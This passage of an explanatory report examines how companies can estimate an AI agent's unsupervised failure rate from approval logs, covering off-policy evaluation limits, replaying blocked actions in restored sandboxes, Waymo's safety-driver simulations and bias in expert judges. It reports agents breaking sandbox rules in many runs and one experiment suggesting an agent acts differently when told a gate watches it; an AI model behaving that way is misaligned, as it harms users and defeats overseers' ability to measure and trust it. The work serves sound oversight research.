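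### When almost every log entry is uninformative

More data would not narrow that range. Where more data does help in principle, the amount needed can grow very quickly with the length of the task. Jajoo (2026) proves this in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* for a setting where the logging policy's choices depend on its earlier ones, as an approver's often do.

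The proof uses a corridor with two lanes that look the same. At each step the agent can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in a known lane. Its chance of a reward is 1/4 if it ends in one lane and 3/4 if it ends in the other. The corridor has two possible versions, which differ only in which lane the agent enters if its first move is to continue. The target policy always continues, so its average reward depends entirely on which version is real.

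In some runs, the logging policy uses a gate, and the rest of the run then gives no information about where the first move would have led. Only runs without a gate are informative, and their share is (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2), where H is the number of steps. At 20 steps, that is about 1 run in 4,400.

The conditions are otherwise favourable to the analyst:

- There are never more than two hidden states at any step, and the logging policy visits both of them often.
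- The logging policy has at least a 1 in 6 chance of taking each of the three actions at every step, so no single action lacks support.
- What happens later in a run gives information about the current hidden state, on average over the histories that could have led to it.
- The analyst knows both policies and both versions of the corridor, and has unlimited computing power.

Even so, for tasks of H steps, where H is at least 3, estimating the target policy's average reward to within 1/8 takes a number of runs proportional to (3/2)^H × log(1/δ). Here δ is the permitted chance of missing that accuracy, and the result holds for δ up to 1/4. A 90 percent chance of success requires 43 runs at 4 steps, 28,441 at 20 steps and 143,982 at 24. If the analyst could watch the target policy itself, seven runs would be enough for a task of any length.

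Jajoo designed this case to be hard and doesn't present it as typical. Approvers who intervene on 4 percent of actions leave 44 percent of 20-step tasks untouched, far more than 1 in 4,400. But an intervention can remove information much as a gate does, and agents' tasks are getting longer. At the same 4 percent, fewer than 2 percent of 100-step tasks would run without intervention. For 200-step tasks, a length that some runs in Rahman and colleagues' study reached, the figure would be only about 1 in 3,500. A company may have good support for every individual action and still have almost no examples of the agent completing a long task by itself.

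### Judging only the untouched tasks

The selective labels problem also applies to whole tasks if an analyst judges the agent only on those without an intervention. Each of these tasks shows the agent's own path from start to finish, but approvers' decisions determined which tasks remained. In the ledger, 221 tasks would remain, 21 of them (9.5 percent) with a harmful action.

Length alone makes the tasks that run without intervention unrepresentative. If approvers intervene on 4 percent of actions, 82 percent of 5-action tasks will run without intervention, but only 13 percent of 50-action tasks will. If a company ran equal numbers of each, 5-action tasks would make up 86 percent of those that ran without intervention.

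Difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose half of a company's 20-action tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent alone would fail 5 percent of the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones, or 32.5 percent overall. Approvers intervene on 1 percent of actions in easy tasks and 7 percent in hard ones, so 82 percent of the easy tasks and 23 percent of the hard ones run untouched. Even if the untouched tasks in each group were typical of that group, only 17 percent of all untouched tasks would fail.

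Giving the untouched hard tasks more weight would correct for this only if the log records which tasks were hard and the untouched ones are typical of them. They probably aren't, because they are the ones in which the agent happened not to propose anything that alarmed the approver. If approvers intervened in every task that was about to go wrong, the untouched tasks would contain no failures, and no weighting could recover the agent's true failure rate.

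In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used logs from an agent that ran with no gate, so they knew the outcomes of the tasks a gate would have interrupted. One gate they considered would have left about 59 percent of runs uninterrupted. At most 17 percent of those runs did harm, compared with 34 percent of all runs.

Untouched tasks can also make an agent look worse than it is. A tired or careless approver leaves some tasks untouched that a colleague would have interrupted, so the harmful tasks she oversees may be overrepresented. When attentive approvers correct small errors at once, few untouched tasks show the agent making a mistake and then repairing it, though it might do this often if it worked alone.

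## Can blocked actions be replayed or judged afterwards?

A company can sometimes find out what a blocked action would have done by replaying it, which means restoring a copy of the system as it stood just before the block and letting the action run there. If the agent then carries on alone in the copy, the company also sees the later steps that the block prevented. An easier option is to ask an expert or an AI model what would probably have happened.

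### What the log settles without a rerun

Zhao and colleagues worked out how much a company can learn from its logs before it changes the rules an agent works under. They apply the new rule to each logged run, step by step, until the first point where it would have acted differently from the old one. This sorts the runs into three groups:

- In an agreeing run, the new rule would have made the same decision at every step, so the log already holds the outcome.
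- In a stopped run, the new rule would have ended the task at some point. The log shows any harm done before then, and the company has to state what it thinks a stop costs.
- In a continuing run, the new rule would have acted differently and the agent would have carried on. The log doesn't show what it would have done next.

The share of harmful runs under the new rule is then:

P(harm) = P(harm, agreeing) + P(harm, stopped) + P(harm, continuing)

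Only the runs that continue need new evidence. This assumes that nothing else changes, such as the model or its tools, and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule.

Suppose an agent made four calls, which a monitoring model scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 for risk, and all four ran. A new gate that ends any run with a score above 0.94 would have stopped this one at the third call. It would have prevented any harm from the fourth call but acted too late to prevent harm from the first. If the gate instead refused the third call and let the agent try something else, the run would have continued, and nobody knows what the agent would have tried.

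A log made under a permissive gate can be used to evaluate a stricter gate that ends the run when it blocks an action, because everything the stricter gate would have allowed did run. The reverse doesn't work, because the first action that only the more permissive gate would allow never ran, and neither did anything that would have followed it. Zhao and colleagues advise companies to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe and use them to evaluate stricter gates.

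Removing an approver is the most permissive change. Of the ledger's 500 tasks, the 221 without an intervention are agreeing runs and the other 279 are continuing runs. The solo outcome is unknown for the 268 continuing runs with no harm before the first intervention, so the solo task failure rate could be anywhere from 6.4 to 60 percent.

Even when a run is stopped, someone has to judge whether stopping it did harm, and the log can't check that judgement. In one test, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 logged runs to predict that an agent would do harm in 3.9 percent of runs under a stopping gate, and the live figure was 3.0 percent. Both figures count a stop as harmless. The gate would have stopped 372 of the logged runs before any harm. If abandoning the task halfway did harm in 16 percent of those, the predicted rate would rise to about 10 percent.

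### Rerunning 7,200 logged tasks

The study's largest experiment used an agent that carried out command-line tasks in a sandbox. A monitor scored each command, but the gate ran every command regardless of its score. The study defined harm as running a command that broke the sandbox's rules, which happened in 34 percent of the 7,200 runs.

Zhao and colleagues then predicted how much harm would remain under two stricter gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again up to twice. They restored the sandbox to its state just before the first command a gate would have refused, refused that command, and let the agent continue. They finalized their predictions before looking at the results of running the same gates live.

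| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the gate would have refused a command | 1,032 (14%) | 2,929 (41%) |
| Harmful runs, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harmful runs, from the log and the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harmful runs with the gate live | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Gate 2 would have left 4,271 runs alone, and the log already showed harm in 387 of them. In another 92, it would have first refused an action at the last step, and 23 of those runs had done harm earlier. The remaining 2,837 needed a rerun, and 730 of them ended with harm on record. That makes 1,140 harmful runs out of 7,200, or 15.8 percent. If all 2,837 reruns had ended in harm, the figure would have been 45.1 percent, the top of the range.

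Shortcuts that avoided the reruns gave worse answers. Treating every refusal as the end of the run gave the low end of each range, because it left out the harm the agent did after trying again. Deleting the refused commands and leaving the rest of the log unchanged overestimated harm by 2.3 points for Gate 1 and 2.5 for Gate 2.

Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a gate only if they could be confident that at most 25 percent of runs did harm and at least 37 percent succeeded. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, Gate 2 passed and Gate 1 failed, and the live runs led to the same decisions. The reruns took 15 percent as many calls to the agent as running both gates live on every task, or 66 percent counting the calls used to make the log.

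The predictions were close but perhaps slightly low. In all four such comparisons in the study, including one with an airline booking agent, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted. For the two gates above, the 90 percent confidence intervals for the gap excluded zero. A gap that small would rarely change a decision when a quarter of runs cause harm, but it would matter to a company that tolerates harm in 1 run in 1,000.

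None of these experiments tested removing an approver. Every log came from a gate that ran every call, and the reruns showed what an agent does after a refusal. Judging blocked actions in an approval log requires the opposite, a rerun in which the blocked action goes ahead. That is riskier than refusing a command, because rerunning a blocked deletion means deleting something, if only in a copy.

If a company had saved the necessary states, it could rerun a random sample of the 268 open tasks in the ledger instead of all of them. Suppose it reruns 50, each from the moment before the first intervention and with nobody intervening, and 10 do harm. At that rate, about 54 of the 268 would be harmful. Adding the 32 tasks in which the log already shows that the agent itself caused harm gives 86 in 500, or 17 percent. The 95 percent interval is roughly 12 to 23 percent, compared with an original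 range more than 50 points wide.

### Running the original action as well

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, came closer to supplying what an approval log lacks. They tested whether AI models could repair other agents' failed runs in a simulated back office for an online shop. A model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes a single replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, runs the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then does the same five times with the agent's original action. The repair's score is the difference between the two success rates.

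Canale and Soulis use runs with the original action as a placebo, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without any help. When the software restarted failed runs at a random step and left the agent's action unchanged, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. Anyone who ran only the replacement action would wrongly credit it with such successes.

For a rewritten or blocked action, a placebo run would supply the outcome missing from the approval log and show what the agent would have done next.

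In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and email him about it. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email. With the original email, one of five continuations succeeded. All five succeeded with seven of the rewrites, and four of five with the other two. Another model changed an earlier refund from €2.66 to €12.26. Three of five continuations succeeded with the original refund, but none did after the change. In an approval log, that change would look like a correction followed by a failure, and a reader would probably blame the agent.

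A second part of the study resembles approval more closely. A supervising model watched each run and saw every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happened. It could let each action proceed or, once per run, replace it, without knowing how the run would end. One supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, intervened in all 62 runs that were heading for failure. Replay showed that it raised the success rate by only 30.6 percentage points, so counting every intervention in the log as a prevented failure would overstate its effect. The best of the five supervisors raised the rate by 45.5 points.

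These figures can't show how often interventions help in ordinary work, because Canale and Soulis chose runs whose outcomes were stable when restarted, and the agents were small models. The simulated shop is also unusually easy to restore because its state is a single data structure. Before each intervention, the software replayed all the earlier actions and checked that every response matched the original exactly.

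### One rerun may not be enough

Even a perfect copy of an environment can give different results on different days. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 points where an agent had to choose what to do. From each copy, they made the agent take one kind of action for a turn, such as asking the user a question, searching for information or making an irreversible change, then let it finish the task as it chose. They tested every kind of action available at each point, 3,115 in total, and scored the results for success, cost and serious errors.

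Across three rounds of labelling, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 points common to all three, even though the agent ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from its choices. Some of the changes may reflect near-ties, where a small difference in cost determines which action ranks first. A simple record of harm or no harm could be more stable.

Small technical differences can make the same model behave differently. Zhao and colleagues found that their agent exactly repeated all 99 logged runs when they kept the inputs, random seeds and server settings the same. When they changed the low-level software that does the model's arithmetic, the agent repeated only 2 of them.

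This noise matters more for judging a particular block than for estimating the overall rate of harm. Suppose each of the ledger's 400 stopped or changed actions has a 20 percent chance of causing harm when it runs. Rerunning each action once would produce about 80 harmful outcomes, which is about the right rate, even if different actions caused harm in a second round. But one rerun is weak evidence of whether a particular block was justified. Even five reruns of the same action would all be harmless about a third of the time.

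Single reruns are especially misleading when harm is rare and severe. If a deletion costs nothing 95 times in 100 and $10,000 the other 5 times, a rerun will usually make the approver look overcautious, even though the average loss is $500. Liu, Jiao and colleagues prove more generally that labels from single runs can favour the action that usually does better over the one with the better average result.

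### What the log has to keep

A company can replay a blocked action only if it saved enough information at the time. LangChain's software saves the agent's state while the agent waits for approval, but a replay also needs the files, databases and other systems that the action would have touched.

Storage can be manageable when the environment is small. Zhao and colleagues saved the sandbox before every command that scored above a low risk threshold, which produced 16,456 states totalling 441 gigabytes. Each save took about three seconds. They later calculated that 6,332 of these states, totalling 173 gigabytes, would have been enough to measure harm under any gate of the same type. An organisation with an approval process could save the state while the approver is deciding and delete the copy if she approves the action unchanged. At the same average size, saved states for the ledger's 400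 interventions would take up about 11 gigabytes, but a company's production database could be thousands of times larger.

| What to keep | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The action exactly as the agent proposed it | Software may otherwise store only the approver's version |
| The approver's decision and any facts behind it | Nobody can recompute a person's decision later |
| The agent's full context, model version, random seed and server settings | The agent may otherwise take a different path |
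| The state of every system the action could touch | The action needs something realistic to act on |
| When each harm occurred | Harm before an intervention is the agent's own; harm afterwards may not be |

Zhao and colleagues found that the log need not record an automated gate's decisions. Software can recompute them from the risk scores, but it can't do this for a human approver's decisions.

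The timing of harm was the most valuable detail in their logs. From 300 runs, they could show with 95 percent confidence that a stopping gate would keep harm to at most 6.4 percent of runs. Without the timing, they could only show a limit of 15.9 percent, because some of the harm might have come before the gate acted. If the ledger did not record timing, we could not identify the 11 tasks in which harm came before the intervention. Only the 21 harmful tasks without an intervention would certainly count as solo failures, and the lower bound on the solo task failure rate would fall from 6.4 to 4.2 percent.

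Saved states may also hold customers' data, so privacy rules can limit how long a company keeps them.

### When a safety driver takes over

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem before developers of AI agents did. When a safety driver takes the wheel, the record can't show whether the car would have crashed otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. The data covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them in 2019 and 2020.

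They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover, and computed where the car would have gone. They then checked whether its simulated path crossed anyone else's recorded path.

If the simulated car's path crossed someone else's recorded path, a crash would not necessarily have followed, because the other person might have reacted. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian, and the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. The driver behind has no need to brake and never does. If the simulation has Waymo's car keep slowing but leaves the car behind on its recorded path, the two collide, although the driver behind would probably have braked. In such cases, Waymo replaced the recorded path with one generated by a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision, calibrated on real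 crashes and near misses.

Waymo's cars were in 20 actual contacts, some of them trivial, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The simulations added 27. Schwall and colleagues counted two of the 20 by their simulated outcomes, because they would have been worse without the safety driver. That makes 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Five of the eight most serious contacts, in which an airbag went off or would have, were simulated, so a record of actual contacts alone would have left out most of them.

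Counting every takeover as an error would have been much less accurate. More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so those 27 contacts must have come from at least 27,000 takeovers.

The simulations covered only a few seconds after each takeover and modeled a single response from other people each time, although real drivers vary. In one case, Schwall and colleagues assumed that a driver going the wrong way was too impaired or tired to swerve. They describe such results as "informative, but not definitive". They also ran the software version in the car at the time. A newer version would have benefited from lessons from those takeovers, so its results could have been misleading. A company that trains an agent on its approvers' corrections and then replays the corrected cases would have the same problem.

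Waymo used these simulations as one input when deciding whether to remove safety drivers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company did not think either simulation or actual driving was enough on its own to justify such a decision.

Since then, cars without safety drivers have produced much better evidence. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, and reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Because no safety driver takes over, nobody has to simulate what the car would have done. The same kind of evidence about an agent would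 come from letting it work alone, so it would be available only after somebody had decided to allow that.

California no longer requires companies that test self-driving vehicles with safety drivers to report disengagements, which are switches out of self-driving mode. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The last reports it published before then covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

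Companies must now report takeovers in which the test driver responded to a malfunction or degraded performance that kept the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new measures. The narrower count should contain fewer needless takeovers, but it may also omit some that prevented a crash. In one of Waymo's simulated collisions, a lorry drove through a stop sign. A takeover to avoid that lorry might not count, because Waymo's car had not malfunctioned.

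### Where the copy differs from the real system

Replaying an agent's blocked action has the same difficulty with other people's reactions, often over a much longer period. Suppose an approver blocks an email that wrongly tells 500 customers their accounts will close. Replay can confirm that the email would have gone out, but not how many customers would have moved their money before a correction reached them, because they never had to make that decision. Waymo could model a driver's next few seconds from a large body of crash data, but few companies have similar data on how customers react to a mistaken email.

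Some systems can't be reset because they belong to somebody else. A company can copy its own refund database but not its bank's payment system. It can rerun the agent with a mock payment system, but the result then shows how the agent performs with the mock. If the real bank would have rejected the payment or processed it twice, the company won't find out unless the mock includes that behaviour.

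Within a company's own systems, restoring a state can still go wrong without anyone noticing. In an early experiment by Zhao and colleagues, all 10 attempts to restore a run partway through failed the checks. Their later method passed the checks in all 3,961 reruns, but the checks compared only files, so they would have missed a program running in the background or a connection about to expire.

Another of their experiments shows that the starting workspace can affect how often an agent does harm. One agent worked on a task for several steps, and a second then took over in the same workspace. The second agent did harm in 11.5 percent of runs. It did harm in 17.8 percent when it started the same tasks in a clean workspace, and in about 11.8 percent when it started from a saved copy of the workspace as the first agent had left it. A company that tests blocked actions in a freshly installed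 sandbox could misjudge the rate of harm by a similar margin, in either direction.

Errors of this kind limit how much reruns can prove. If the chance of harm after restoring a state is within γ of the chance in live operation, and a share m of all tasks has to be judged by rerun, these errors can shift the estimated failure rate by as much as m × γ. In the example with 50 reruns, m is 268 in 500, or 54 percent. Suppose the true failure rate is 17 percent and the company will accept up to 20 percent. If restoring a state could change the chance of harm by more than about 5 or 6 percentage points, no number of reruns could reliably show that the agent meets the standard.

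An agent may also behave differently when it is told that something is checking its actions. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks twice with a gate that could stop a run, and mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions only the second time. The gate ended 153 runs when the instructions didn't mention it and 181 when they did. The agent did harm in 10 runs each time. The experiment can't show whether the agent was responding to the mention of a gate or just to a longer prompt.

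Approval logs are likely to contain such cues, because an approver's refusal is evidence to the agent that someone is reading its proposals. A rerun that starts before the first refusal avoids part of the problem. If the agent's instructions also mention the approver, the company would have to remove that text and rerun the whole task, since the agent might have taken different first steps without it. A new version of the model might also take different first steps. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the logged inputs, it did not reproduce any of the 99 runs.

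### Asking someone what would have happened

If nobody saved the state, or running the action would be too dangerous even in a copy, a company can ask people who know the systems to judge whether each blocked action would have done harm. These reviewers can read hundreds of cases in the time it takes to build one realistic copy of a server, and an AI model can read thousands. However, their judgements are predictions, and several things can distort them.

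Hindsight is one problem with judging blocked actions afterwards. Suppose an approver blocks an agent from clearing an old database, and two days later the company discovers that it held the only copy of some customer records. An expert who knows this will correctly say that the action would have done harm, but will be a poor judge of whether the agent or the approver should have seen the danger at the time. Companies often want the same review to answer both questions, so it helps to ask them separately.

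Knowing how one action turned out can also affect how an expert judges another. When an approver rewrites an agent's action, the expert sees the outcome of the rewritten version. Suppose the agent proposed a $900 refund, and the approver changed it to $90, which satisfied the customer. The $900 then looks like an obvious mistake. An expert shown only the original request might have had to check what the customer was owed.

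Canale and Soulis measured how much knowing a run's outcome helps AI judges. They tested four models on the same 62 failed runs, both live and afterwards, when the models saw the whole run and were told it had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when judging afterwards and by 30.6 points when judging live. The other three models showed no clear difference, though 62 runs are too few to rule out a moderate one. A company that chooses an AI judge for its ability to explain known failures may therefore find that it performs worse than expected on actions whose outcomes nobody knows.

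An expert who knows that an approver blocked an action may also misjudge it. The block suggests that something was wrong, so an expert who finds no problem may assume that the approver had a good reason. If the expert agrees with every block, the labels add no information beyond the block rate. Experts could review blocked and approved actions mixed together, without seeing the decisions. But the approver's notes may hold the only record of a decisive fact, such as a phone call confirming that a missing parcel had arrived. The company would have to keep such facts in the case file and remove the verdict, which is slow work if the approver wrote both in the same sentence.

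Taking the majority view of several judges does not solve this. For each failed run, Canale and Soulis compared the step each model chose with the step most of the other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often, in 87 percent of cases, but ranked eighth out of 13 at repairing the runs. Across all the models, the rank correlation between agreement and successful repair was 0.43, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

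Finally, the consequences may depend on facts missing from the log, such as the contents of a script that a command would have run. Predicting whether the agent would have noticed and repaired its mistake, which matters for the solo task failure rate, is even harder. In those cases experts should be able to answer "don't know", and the analyst should allow for both possibilities, harmful and harmless, as in the worst-case bounds.

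If the company can rerun even a few actions, it can use the results to correct the experts' labels. Suppose experts judge that 240 of the ledger's 400 stopped or changed actions would have been harmful. Adding the 48 harmful approved actions gives an unsupervised error rate of 2.9 percent. The company then reruns a random 24 of the 240, and 15 do harm. It also reruns a random 16 of the 160 that the experts thought harmless, and 1 does harm. Scaling up these results gives an estimated 150 harmful actions among the 240 and 10 among the 160. With the 48 approved actions, the corrected rate is 208 in 10,000, or about 2.1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.6 percent. The experts' original figure lies above that interval, so the company learns from the 40 reruns that the experts were too pessimistic.
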